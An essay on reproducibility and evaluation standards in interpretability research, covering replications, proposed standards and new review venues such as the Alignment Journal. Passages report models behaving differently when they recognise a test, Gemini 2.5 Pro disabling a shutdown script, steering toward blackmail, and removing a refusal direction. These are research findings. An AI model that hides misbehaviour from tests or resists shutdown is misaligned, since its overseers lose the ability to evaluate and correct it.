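A replication of Wang and colleagues' work on indirect objects in GPT-2 small found that the same three heads, the main name movers, had the largest effect in favor of the right name, and the same two heads had the largest effect against it. Another result was only partly reproduced. Changing the signals from the S-inhibition heads weakened the contributions of two of the three name movers, as expected, but slightly strengthened the third's.

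Ablating all three name movers left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.484 before and 3.520 after), which fits the original finding that backup heads compensate.

In the other study, Marks and Tegmark found a direction in the activations of Llama 2 13B that separates true statements from false ones. Adding it while the model processed a false statement closed 85% of the gap between how the model classified false and true statements. Bayat Makou and colleagues got 88%. When they subtracted the direction from true statements, they got 98%, compared with 97% in the original. The accuracy of truth probes was less stable, with differences of up to 10.5 percentage points.

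These encouraging results show that the measurements are repeatable, but the interpretations could still be wrong. Anyone with GPT-2 can find the main heads of the indirect object circuit again, yet the circuit failed all three of the strict statistical tests that other researchers applied to it. Similarly, a direction that changes whether a model answers "true" might represent something other than truth, such as how common a statement is, and repeating the same experiment wouldn't reveal this.

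These cases also don't give an overall success rate for the field. The researchers picked famous results, and Bayat Makou and colleagues reproduced selected findings to demonstrate their software. Estimating a rate would require trying to replicate every paper in a random sample.

### What gets in the way

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the rhyme experiment exactly because both Claude 3.5 Haiku and the transcoder used to study it are private. Maar and colleagues give this as a reason for designing a simpler method. In their survey of feature superposition, Shi and colleagues note that several measurements from companies' self-published reports on proprietary models face the same obstacle. Cost is a problem even with open models. According to Maar and colleagues, training a cross-layer transcoder for even a modest model takes days on an expensive processor.

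Missing details make published results harder to check. Jacopin found that Anthropic's report didn't give the strength of the intervention or the probability of the injected word without the intervention, and that its figures were interactive graphics rather than tables of numbers. The strength matters because the best setting ranged from 1 to 25 across Jacopin's experiments.

The choice of feature mattered even more. In one case, replacing the injected feature with another reasonable choice changed the increase in the word's probability from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold. Even then, the probability reached only 0.009, so a paper that reported only the ratio would greatly exaggerate the effect.

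Agreeing on one setting wouldn't be enough. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied several defensible choices in circuit search across 1,320 runs and reports that the evidence changed at a "flip rate" of 0.73. Standardizing the most influential choice, the metric, lowered the rate by only 0.14. One of the seven search objectives documented in a public software library didn't run on the library's own standard task.

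Replicators make mistakes too. An earlier study by Jacopin reported that rhyme features were active just before the rhyme, with values as high as 0.98. Its code read the activations from the wrong place in the network, and the correct values were exactly zero. Publishing the code lets other people find such errors.

Researchers also get little credit for this work. BlackboxNLP (2026) says papers on the practical difficulties of interpretability methods often lack a suitable venue because their scope is narrow. This can distort the literature even if every author is honest. If 20 groups try a worthless method and each has a 5% chance of a good result, we would expect about one success. If the other 19 have nowhere to publish, readers will see one positive paper and no negative ones.

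BlackboxNLP held a reproducibility challenge for its October 2026 workshop in Budapest and welcomed negative results. AI agents may also make replication easier. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) includes tasks in which agents replicate published findings, such as the indirect object circuit.

Jacopin submitted an earlier version of the rhyme study to the challenge. That version concluded that the small models improvise their rhymes. The reviewers objected that the evidence showed only that Jacopin hadn't found a plan, and one asked how small an effect the experiment could have detected. The original 20 lines per condition were far too few, so Jacopin reran the experiment with thousands of lines, and only then discovered that the injected word was appearing at the start of the line.

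## What standards have been proposed, and what are the objections?

The reviewers whose questions led Jacopin to rerun the rhyme experiment had no agreed standard to cite. Interpretability researchers have proposed several, but the same paper can meet one and fail another because the proposals are based on different ideas of what an explanation is for.

### Claims that could turn out to be wrong

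Leavitt and Morcos argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) that researchers should propose hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong. They criticized, among other things, attention heat maps and pictures of what a neuron responds to. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeat the criticism in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, arguing that such pictures help researchers build intuitions about a model but often don't commit them to a claim that could turn out to be false.

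Suppose a heat map of a film review highlights "brilliant", and the author concludes that the model relies on emotional words. Almost any map would fit that conclusion. The author could instead predict that replacing "brilliant" with "competent" will lower the model's probability of "positive" by at least 0.2 in nine reviews out of ten. If the probability falls that much in only four out of ten, the claim is wrong.

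Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* makes falsifiability part of the definition of mechanistic interpretability. On their view, an explanation of a circuit doesn't qualify if no experiment could refute it.

Lee and colleagues also want claims to be reproducible and predictive. To be reproducible in their sense, an interpretation must hold for inputs unlike the ones that suggested it, in addition to giving the same numbers when the same code is rerun. In their example, a model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish has to choose a gender, and it chooses the masculine "el doctor". A researcher finds a neuron that causes the masculine word. In the invented training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so the neuron could be detecting doctors, which would be a bias, or men, which wouldn't.

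Both readings are falsifiable and fit all the data. Their predictions differ only on new sentences, such as one about a man who drives a bus. A researcher with a predictive interpretation can say in advance how the neuron will respond to such a sentence.

The same paper rates four families of methods. One is the concept bottleneck model, which estimates concepts that experts have defined and labeled, then uses those estimates to produce its output.

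| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These ratings are judgments, and some are debatable. The "yes" for probes looks generous, since the accuracy of truth probes was among the less stable results that Bayat Makou and colleagues tried to reproduce. The first "no" for attention is also odd, because Jain and Wallace tested claims about attention by changing the attention weights, and some of those claims failed.

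The main difficulty with falsifiability, which Jacovi and Goldberg raised, is that explanations are approximations, so an author who claims that one always holds will be proved wrong. A prediction therefore needs a tolerance, like the nine reviews out of ten above, but the standard doesn't specify how large it can be, so a prediction that the effect will appear in two reviews out of ten is also falsifiable.

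### Matching the claim to the evidence

A claim can pass a fair test and still go beyond what the test showed. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) aims to prevent this with a ladder of three kinds of claim, taken from Judea Pearl's work on causal inference. Evidence from one rung doesn't establish a claim on a higher rung. The paper's example is refusal, when a chatbot declines to answer a harmful request. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around refusal.

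| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusal? | A probe can read refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the conditions tested | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
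| Counterfactual | For one successful jailbreak, what change would have produced a refusal? | On this prompt, this change would have caused a refusal | The same change works on other prompts |

If h is an activation, h′ a value that the researcher chooses, and x₀ one particular prompt, the three quantities are:

association: P(refusal | h)

intervention: P(refusal | do(h = h′))

counterfactual: the model's response to x₀ if h had been h′

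The "do" marks a value that the researcher sets rather than observes. Suppose a model refuses 50% of a set of prompts, but 95% of the prompts on which h is high. A probe that reads h will predict refusals well. But an earlier layer may detect harmful requests and cause both the high h and the refusal through separate paths. Then setting h high on every prompt will leave the refusal rate at 50%. If h itself causes refusals, the rate will rise.

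The third rung, counterfactuals, applies awkwardly to neural networks. In medicine, counterfactuals can't be observed because a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient. A researcher can run the same prompt twice and change h the second time, but Joshi and colleagues point out that the researcher must still specify what else stays fixed. For example, whether GPT-2's name mover heads were necessary for an answer depends on whether we let the backup heads react. Joshi and colleagues still consider it an open research question when activation patching amounts to a genuine counterfactual.

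Under the standard proposed by Joshi and colleagues, authors would state the exact quantity they are estimating, such as the change in the refusal rate when h is set to zero. They would also describe their intended interventions and the rival explanations they can't distinguish with their evidence. This overlaps with Lin and Liu's disclosure rule, but Joshi and colleagues also draw on theorems about when data are sufficient to determine a single answer.

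One such theorem concerns a kind of sparse autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts differing in several concepts at once. The autoencoder provably recovers the concepts, apart from their order and scale, if the pairs vary enough. It can't separate sentiment from topic, for example, if the two always change together. A researcher who knows the theorem can check this assumption by looking for pairs in which only the sentiment changes.

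Joshi and colleagues coded 186 claims from 50 papers to find out how often authors overreach. About half were worded in a way that readers could take to mean more than the evidence supported. For instance, authors often relied on patching to say that a component "encodes" something or that they had found "the" circuit. But the coders judged a claim's strength largely by its verb, so an author who used "encodes" to mean only that a probe can find the information would still have counted as possibly overclaiming. Joshi and colleagues attribute the problem to the field's unsettled terminology rather than to unreliable findings.

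Joshi and colleagues also concede that counterfactual guarantees are exceptionally hard to obtain. Many users may not need them. Researchers can make a model refuse requests by adding steering vectors to its activations, and concepts extracted from a chess program have helped grandmasters improve. Neither success required proof that only one explanation was possible. Joshi and colleagues answer that such successes may not last, because an edited fact can revert when somebody paraphrases the question, and probes can fail on new kinds of data.

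### Judging an explanation by its use

Other researchers would make usefulness the main test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team's overall aim is for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) to go well. It now asks researchers to choose a "North Star", which is a stepping stone towards that aim, and a "proxy task" that measures progress on today's models.

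The team changed its mind partly because of its work on sparse autoencoders, which it studied for much of 2024. It had measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild a model's activations from a few features. The scores improved, but it was unclear what a given error meant for understanding the model. The team learned more from practical tests. For example, it had predicted that probes built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

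Google DeepMind's main example of success comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it recognized them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. They had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

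The team recommends trying simple methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the researchers read its chain of thought and found that it seemed confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. They added a sentence to the prompt saying that shutdown took priority, and the model always complied, so they didn't need to look inside the network.

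Researchers can also test understanding with a proxy task. In one study, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it. For exploratory work, Google DeepMind accepts any successful prediction about the model's behavior, as long as the evidence doesn't rely solely on interpretability's own concepts. A finding that a steering vector makes a model blackmail people more often would count for more than a finding that a feature is "causally meaningful" and seems to represent awareness of being tested.

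Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose a similar standard for a wider range of purposes. They call a piece of work actionable if it leads to decisions outside interpretability that people wouldn't otherwise have made. Their checklist asks authors to:

1. Identify a specific problem that the work should eventually help to solve.
2. Decide who would use the results, such as developers, doctors or regulators.
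3. Propose a concrete action.
4. Carry it out, where possible, and show its effects.
5. Use large models and realistic data.
6. Check that the method beats standard alternatives, works in other settings, leaves unrelated abilities intact and gives its users explanations they can use.

Comparison with standard alternatives may be the hardest requirement to meet. Papers often compare interpretability methods only with each other, which Orgad and colleagues call "grading on a curve". They cite the AxBench benchmark, in which prompting and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. Even researchers who want to do useful work find it difficult to make that work actionable. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions were marked insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer.

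Potts rejects the claim that interpretability has produced no improvements. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find what was then the best image classifier. The discovery of induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated sequences, later led to better designs for a different kind of language model. Potts also cites informal analysis that helped models handle much longer texts, although a sceptic could reasonably call that ordinary engineering.

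Potts concedes more on safety, and in August 2025 could not point to a safety success for interpretability. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, OpenAI noticed the problem in the model's behavior and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, the fix did not require circuit analysis. The later work on Sonnet 4.5 is a plausible candidate for a safety success.

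### Useful but wrong

A method can work even if the explanation that comes with it is false. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose highlights only signal whether its answer is right. The highlights would help users decide when to trust the system, so it would probably do well on a checklist that covered only usefulness, though Orgad and colleagues also include faithfulness among their criteria.

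The Sonnet 4.5 result is a practical example. Google DeepMind notes that the steering vector might have contained concepts related to misalignment, in which case the intervention could have caused the bad behavior it seemed to reveal. The team doesn't think this happened, but if it did, the 8% figure doesn't estimate how Claude would behave outside a test. The result is therefore useful to Anthropic only if the explanation of the vector is roughly right.

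*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly favorable review of the pragmatic proposal, raises another problem, Goodhart's law. The harder researchers optimize a proxy task, the more likely it is to drift from the real goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that is triggered only when a model writes "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team's remedy is to keep looking for ways the task and the goal could diverge.

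Joshi and colleagues argue that relying on proxy tasks leads back to the problem of identifiability, because success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also solve the task but fail at the real goal. This seems right for claims about future models, which are Google DeepMind's ultimate concern. It matters much less to someone who only wants to repair one model and can test the repair directly.

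### The case for fuller understanding

The forum post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to keeping interpretability's tools while judging them by a chosen downstream metric. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) argues in detail for continuing to aim at a full understanding of neural networks.

Gao compares this with debugging software. A programmer can print out a few values and guess what went wrong, or use a debugger to step through the program and discover several mistaken assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from today's models. If we know why a safety method works, we have a better chance of noticing when it's about to stop working.

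Gao thinks ambitious research can measure its progress too. Researchers could write explanations of a network's features, predict the features' activations from those explanations, and run the network on the predicted values. If the explanations are good enough, the network should still work. According to Gao, every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics proposed so far, so researchers have to use weaker ones. This creates an incentive problem, because a better circuit can look no more impressive than an older one if it is tested more strictly. Gao wants the field to value rigor more when judging such papers.

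Gao's evidence of progress comes from training networks with very few connections. Gao and colleagues explained behaviors in these networks with about half a dozen channels and neurons, while GPT-2's indirect object circuit, which explains a behavior of roughly similar complexity, has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each. They also used a somewhat stricter ablation, replacing everything outside the circuit with averages over the whole training distribution instead of over sentences from one task.

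The comparison isn't quite fair, as Gao partly acknowledges, because these networks were trained under a constraint that made them easier to interpret. Neurons chosen at random from them are much less interpretable than those in the published circuits. The method can't scale to the largest models, but Gao hopes it will reveal patterns that help researchers understand bigger networks.

One commenter on Gao's post doubted that full understanding is possible even in principle, because no person could hold all the details of a large model in mind. To answer even one question with certainty, a researcher would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns the answer, and backup heads make this hard in practice. The commenter asked how settling for a good but incomplete argument would differ from the pragmatic approach, but still wanted ambitious research to continue, partly because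 it seems more likely to apply to very different AI systems.

### Models that people can read directly

Training a network to be easier to read is a small step towards the inherently interpretable models that Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions. A separate explanation of a model has to differ from it somewhere, or it would be the same model. If a bank decides loans with a short scoring sheet, the sheet is both the model and the explanation, so the two can't differ.

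The obvious objection is that a simple model will make more mistakes. Rudin's answer depends on the Rashomon set, which contains all the models that are almost as accurate as the best one. The name comes from a film in which several witnesses give different accounts of the same event. If L(f) is the error rate of model f, L* is the lowest error rate of any model under consideration, and ε is a small allowance, then:

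Rashomon set = all models f with L(f) ≤ L* + ε

Suppose the best model for predicting loan repayment is wrong 13% of the time, and the bank will accept an error rate one percentage point higher. The set of acceptable models then contains every model that is wrong at most 14% of the time. Repayment depends partly on things that no application form can record, such as a later illness. No model can predict these, so many different models may do about equally well. Rudin argues that a large set probably includes a simple model, which the bank could use with little or no loss of accuracy.

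In one of Rudin's examples, a list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offenses predicted rearrest about as accurately as the proprietary tool COMPAS. But the argument from Rashomon sets gives a reason to look for a simple model without guaranteeing that one exists.

In Lipton's pneumonia example, a readable model such as a scoring sheet would let a doctor see that asthma lowered a patient's estimated risk, realize why, and remove that line. With a post-hoc explanation, the doctor would also have to question whether the model really used asthma that way.

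The strongest objection is that nobody has a readable model that performs as well as a large network on tasks such as writing text. A scoring sheet works when each input already means something, like income or age, but a single pixel or word fragment means little by itself. Concept bottleneck models are meant to solve this by using meaningful intermediate concepts that experts define. Lee and colleagues report that doctors' corrections improved such a model's assessments of knee X-rays, but that the concepts don't transfer easily to other tasks. Google DeepMind sees some progress on inherently interpretable models, but no sign that they will become cheap enough for the most capable systems.

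Some sceptics go further and think quality and interpretability inevitably conflict. The COMPAS example is evidence against this as a general rule, but it doesn't show that the conflict disappears for language models. Potts, who hopes for better explanation methods, offers no example of a readable model that performs as well as a language model. Rudin's advice therefore seems strongest for decisions based on a table of meaningful facts, where a simple model is easy to try first, but it doesn't cover how to check an explanation of a chatbot.

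### Could strict standards hold back discovery?

Some researchers worry that demanding too much too early would stop good ideas from developing. Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, answered the pragmatic proposal with a story about Venetian glassmaking. As Orgad and colleagues summarize the argument, nobody can yet tell which techniques will lead to something useful. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post made a similar point by asking readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before inventing their theories, how those theories would change the world. Potts wants the field to remain "creative, chaotic", but with deeper theory and more practical successes.

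Interpretability also has examples of work that found a use only later. In 2021, Geva and colleagues described MLP blocks as a kind of memory that matches patterns and retrieves associated information. They proposed no specific use for this idea, but other researchers built on it to edit facts in language models.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic supervised a project that began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. The researchers experimented for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent this character. They asked only afterward whether strengthening it could make a model harder to jailbreak. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the project might have made no progress if it had started with a proxy task.

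The team still advises most researchers to explore for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, and then look for an objective test of what they have found. It grants that this might mean missing some breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work the field needs. It thinks Lindsey's team can explore more freely because that team is often among the first to examine a new model, so there is usually something interesting to find.

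These are stories about projects that succeeded. Nobody has counted the exploratory projects that produced nothing, so the stories can't show how much freedom is worthwhile.

The proposed standards also restrict exploration to different degrees. Falsifiability and the causal ladder apply to the conclusions a paper draws, so someone who notices an odd correlation can publish it as a correlation, and others can test whether it has a causal role. A usefulness requirement could exclude the same paper even if everything in it were true. Orgad and colleagues try to avoid this by saying that exploratory work is necessary and need not lead to action immediately, but reviewers who adopt their checklist would have to remember that exception.

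### One claim, several verdicts

A hypothetical paper claims to have found "the direction that makes this chatbot refuse harmful requests". Removing the direction from the model's activations cuts refusals from 96% to 8% on 200 harmful requests, and adding it raises refusals from 2% to 90% on 200 harmless ones. Random directions of the same length have almost no effect. Google DeepMind cites a real finding of this kind as a good example of a mechanistic claim that makes a testable prediction.

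| Standard | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifiable | Pass | Removing the direction could have left refusals unchanged |
| Reproducible and predictive | Not yet | The authors tried only one kind of text |
| Causal | Pass for a weaker claim | The evidence shows that this direction affects refusals on average, not that it is the only mechanism |
| Useful | Depends on the alternatives | A different prompt or some fine-tuning might work just as well |
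| Full understanding | Fail | Most of the computation behind a refusal remains unexplained |
| Inherently interpretable | Fail | People still can't read the model itself |

The second verdict could easily become a failure. Lee and colleagues cite a refusal feature that was found with chat-formatted text but failed to generalize to ordinary web text.

A result could also meet the practical standard and fail the causal one. Suppose the direction represents the danger of a request rather than refusal itself. Removing it would still stop most refusals, because they depend on the model representing the request as dangerous. Someone who only wants the refusals to stop, perhaps to test the model's knowledge, would have a working method, but the paper's explanation would be wrong, since the direction would affect much more than refusals.

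Researchers could check this by removing the direction and asking the model to rate how dangerous each request is. If the ratings hardly change, the direction probably affects refusal more specifically. If the model now rates instructions for making a bomb as harmless, the paper's description of the direction should change, even though all the original measurements were correct.

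## Can new journals and review processes raise standards?

A reviewer of the refusal paper could ask for that last test, in which the model rates how dangerous each request is. Whether one does depends on who reviews the paper and how much time they spend on it. In 2026 several groups tried to make this kind of scrutiny more likely. One launched a journal that pays its reviewers, and another proposed that reviewing continue after publication. A workshop and a large conference made room for replications. So far there is one well-documented case of a paper that improved as a result, and very little systematic evidence.

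### What the Alignment Journal accepts

On October 22, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in their new journal, *The Alignment Journal*, that it was open to all submissions. It covers AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want, with an emphasis on future systems more capable than humans.

Only some interpretability research is within the Alignment Journal's scope. Under the rules it published in September, a paper's main claim should still matter after "the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". The editors reject some papers without review, including interpretability papers that report what researchers found in a model "without a formal claim about what such findings can establish".

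Sutter and colleagues' proof that a flexible enough map can match almost any algorithm to a network would fit these rules well, because it concerns a whole class of methods. Wang and colleagues' paper on the circuit for indirect objects probably wouldn't, because it describes one behavior of GPT-2 small. The rules also exclude papers that introduce benchmarks, so the editors would reject the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark paper.

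The journal says it wants more negative results, including refutations of published work, but these have to meet the same condition. Jacopin's finding that Gemma 2 2B doesn't store a plan for its rhyme at the line break is about a single model, so a proof that a common kind of patching can't locate such plans would have a better chance of acceptance. Even if the journal's reviewing turns out to be excellent, then, most papers about circuits and features will still go to other venues.

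Papers that reach the reviewers must meet three criteria. The claims must be correct and improve our understanding of intelligent systems, and the paper should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. Under the first criterion, authors must display a caveat as prominently as its seriousness deserves, if necessary in the abstract. The journal encourages authors to share code and data but doesn't require it, though reviewers can count missing materials against a paper.

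Eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions. They include Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who studies how networks develop during training, and Andrew Saxe, a theoretical neuroscientist. For each submission they usually recruit an "action editor" to run the review. Members of a separate advisory board, including Paul Christiano and Scott Aaronson, don't normally handle papers but can agree to hear complaints against the editors.

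### The reviewer abstract

When a journal accepts a paper after confidential review, readers learn that the reviewers were eventually satisfied, but not whether they had doubts about an experiment or thought only specialists needed to read the paper. In plans published in April 2026, the Alignment Journal proposed having one of the reviewers write a second abstract, to be printed next to the authors' own.

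Its instructions suggest 150 to 500 words on the paper's contents, strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. The reviewer should avoid an overall verdict and describe each deficiency specifically, so that readers can judge for themselves. The abstract should mention any missing code or data needed to reproduce the work.

The journal's organizers had already tried this on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference on the mathematics of alignment. One of the papers modeled how a network might divide limited capacity between general-purpose circuits and circuits for single tasks. The authors wrote in their abstract that general capabilities "emerge abruptly at a threshold model scale". The reviewer, Rif A. Saurous, explained that the model involves no learning, that the authors don't explain why the jump happens, and that nobody yet knows which parameter values are realistic. Someone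 who read only the authors' abstract could easily have mistaken the jump for a discovery about real networks.

Another ODYSSEY paper, closer to interpretability, identified random networks whose outputs behave almost like random numbers and proposed using them to study the limits of interpretability. An anonymous reviewer called the mathematics a useful but "fairly straightforward extension of known results". The reviewer also spelled out the practical implication that a complete explanation of a network ought to account for any very surprising property it has.

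Authors don't have to endorse a reviewer abstract. If they want it changed, the editors try to find wording that both sides accept, and if that fails, the authors can withdraw the paper. The organizers had expected conflict over this at ODYSSEY but saw very little. The reviewers may have been fair, or they may have softened their criticism because they knew the authors would read it.

Rejected papers get no reviewer abstract. Since the journal requires every submission to be on a preprint server, a paper that reviewers found badly flawed will stay online without their objections attached. The April plan would let reviewers post adapted versions of their comments, but they would have to volunteer to criticize a colleague in public.

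### What a reviewer would earn

Reviewers in machine learning normally work for free. In a forum discussion of *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, an earlier proposal, one commenter with several physics publications recalled getting only one useful remark from peer review, about a typo in an equation. The April plan tries to buy something better, at roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. The journal gave a possible formula with four parts, which works out as follows for a 20-page paper:

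| Part of the payment | Standard review, within three weeks | Excellent review, within two weeks, plus abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Base: $100 + $20 per page | $500 | $500 |
| Base doubled if the review is excellent | $0 | $500 |
| $100 for each week before the four-week deadline | $100 | $200 |
| Writing the reviewer abstract | $0 | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

Two reviews of the first kind and one of the second would cost $2,700. This is close to the average of about $3,000 per paper that the organizers consider reasonable. They point out that a typical research paper in the United States costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

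The formula rewards care more than speed. An excellent review of this paper earns an extra $500, as much as finishing five weeks early would, and the deadline is only four weeks. But someone has to recognize that a review is excellent. Suppose a reviewer spends two days rerunning the main experiment of a circuit paper and finds that it works. This may add only one sentence to the report, while a reviewer who only read the paper could fill three pages with suggestions. Unless the editor knows what each reviewer did, the second review may look better.

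Another weak point is that the page count excludes appendices, where interpretability papers often put their control experiments. The organizers say they could adjust the count for papers with long appendices.

They list several other risks. Reviewers may resent an editor's judgment of their work, or suspect that favorable reviews earn more. Editors could favor their friends, or prefer short papers because these cost less to review. Outsiders might see the scheme as a way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money. Some of the best-qualified people can't accept payment at all, including most staff of the UK AI Security Institute and foreign students on certain visas. The journal would let them direct the money to a charity, but it admits that this is a much weaker incentive.

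### The trial at ODYSSEY

ODYSSEY's organizers offered reviewers simpler terms: $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one, and another $100 for the reviewer abstract. Papers averaged 2.5 reviews at about $300 each, so the total cost, including the abstract, was roughly $850 per paper.

The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to respond in the discussions that followed the conference. The organizers thought this might be a reason to pay for the whole exchange rather than the first report. They also acknowledged that the conference deadline could explain why the first reports were prompt. When they described the trial in April, they had not yet sent the payments or asked participants for feedback.

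This shows that reviewers will write public abstracts for $100 and that authors will mostly tolerate them. The organizers reported no comparison with unpaid reviewers and no count of errors, so we can't tell whether payment led reviewers to find more mistakes. Their plan for adjusting the payments wouldn't measure this either. It would track how quickly reviews arrive, whether editors agree about their quality and how satisfied the authors are. A review could do well on all three and still miss a bug like the one Huang found, where the code altered all of GPT-2's attention heads instead of one.

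### What the journal adopted at launch

On the day it opened to everyone, the Alignment Journal promised on its home page to pay reviewers, with a bonus for early reviews, and to publish a "review summary" (a new name for the reviewer abstract) with every paper. The page listed no amounts or extra pay for quality, so reviewers couldn't tell from it whether the $600 and $1,500 examples still applied.

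The Alignment Journal also kept its plan to let people volunteer for particular papers. Submissions that pass the editors' first check appear on the home page, where any researcher can offer to review them. SciPost Physics, a successful newer journal, already invites any researcher to report on papers under review. The Alignment Journal's organizers hope that people who choose a paper will read it more closely than people who are assigned one.

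The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) dropped its yearly deadline a week later for a similar reason. Its editors explained that a conference that assigns all its reviewers at once ends up choosing them by availability and not necessarily by expertise. The journal now accepts papers all year and lets editors who know the topic pick the reviewers.

When the Alignment Journal launched, its home page listed four papers under review. Three of the nine reviewer places were filled, and two papers had no reviewers yet. This was the first day of open submissions, so the numbers are little evidence of how well the journal works, but finding willing experts is the hard part of its design. None of the four papers was mainly about interpretability, although one included it in a survey of more than 20 proposed ways to control superintelligent AI.

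### Would this design have saved Distill?

Distill closed mainly because institutions didn't treat its articles differently for having appeared in a journal, and because its volunteer editors were exhausted.

The Alignment Journal avoids most of the work that wore those editors out. It doesn't plan to support interactive graphics, it takes manuscripts in any format, and its organizers were prepared to launch with only PDFs. Its editors aren't supposed to spend 50 hours improving an article before deciding whether to reject it. The journal's paid head of operations and software lead could also take over some of the administration.

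The editors' workload is a bigger worry. Under the April plan, the journal would pay reviewers but not editors, and the organizers gave the lack of pay for editors as one reason for asking reviewers to write the public abstract. Editors would still have to find experts for every paper, judge the reviews and moderate the discussions. Distill's experience suggests that volunteers can keep this up for only a few years.

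It is also unclear whether publishing in the journal will help anyone's career. Like Distill, it has the formal features that universities look for, such as permanent identifiers for its articles. But it is archival, so a doctoral student who publishes there gives up the chance to present the same paper at a famous conference, although the journal does accept substantially expanded versions of conference papers. It also offers authors criticism from reviewers with a reason to be thorough, which Distill's editors doubted journals could provide. If the reviews are as good as intended, they could attract authors before the journal has any prestige.

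Paying reviewers creates a new dependence on funding. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is covering the first year, with additional support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. At $3,000 per paper, reviewer payments alone would cost $300,000 a year for 100 papers.

### A place for replications

A journal with better reviewers can still reject a replication for being too narrow. In 2026, BlackboxNLP created a special track for such work, with double-blind review and papers of up to six pages. The call for papers mentions two of the problems that prompted the track: some methods produce plausible explanations of random networks, and some findings about BERT and GPT-2 may hold only for particular datasets or models.

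The workshop asked authors to reproduce an established interpretability result and add something the original lacked, such as a random baseline or a test on a new model or dataset. It also asked for effect sizes, which measure how large a difference is rather than how unlikely it is to be due to chance. Suppose a probe is right 71% of the time on a trained network and 70% on a random one. With 100,000 test sentences for each, chance would almost never produce a gap that large, so the result is highly significant. But training added only one percentage point, which readers could miss if the paper reports only the significance test.

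Papers reached the track through a reproducibility challenge. BlackboxNLP suggested four ways to approach a published paper:

- **Baselines:** put more effort into the methods that the paper's own method beat, or add trivial and random ones.
- **Ablation:** remove parts of the proposed method (not parts of the network) to find out which of them produce the reported gains.
- **Generalizability:** try the method on other models, tasks or software.
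- **Evaluation:** measure the results differently, or test whether they help people.

The first of these would have helped in the dispute between NLP researchers and the newer mechanistic interpretability community, where a common complaint was that new methods were compared only with weak alternatives.

Such studies are hard to publish because most conferences reward novelty. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026), from the organizers of a similar program, notes that a replication doesn't introduce a new architecture or dataset or beat a record. Reviewers can dismiss a successful replication as something they already knew and blame a failed one on the replicator, who then has to run more experiments to show that the new code isn't at fault.

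Jacopin's rhyme study, which went through the challenge, is the best evidence so far that any of these changes can improve a paper. The reviewers' questions led to a much larger experiment and a more cautious conclusion. An ordinary workshop might have rejected the first version as too narrow without asking those questions.

It's only one paper, and we know about it because its author described the process. Nobody has compared the challenge's papers before and after review. And the improvement was to the replication, not to the study it examined.

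### The reproducibility track at NeurIPS

Joelle Pineau started the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) at a conference in 2018, and it has tried to reward the work of reproducing papers since then. At first, participants picked a paper, tried to reproduce it and reported the results. The University of Amsterdam built a course around the challenge, which gave students a reason to do work that established researchers usually avoid.

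The organizers then looked for ways to give participants more credit. They published the early reports in ReScience, a journal for reproducing computational research, and moved to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) in 2023. In 2025 they held their own conference at Princeton, and in 2026 the challenge became an official track at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences.

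Authors first submit to TMLR, whose reviewers judge the paper in the usual way. The MLRC committee then gives it what NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* calls a "light compatibility review", mainly to check that it is about reproducibility. The paper remains a TMLR publication and doesn't appear in the NeurIPS proceedings. Authors get a less rushed review than a conference would give them and still reach a conference audience, but hiring committees that count NeurIPS papers may not count this one.

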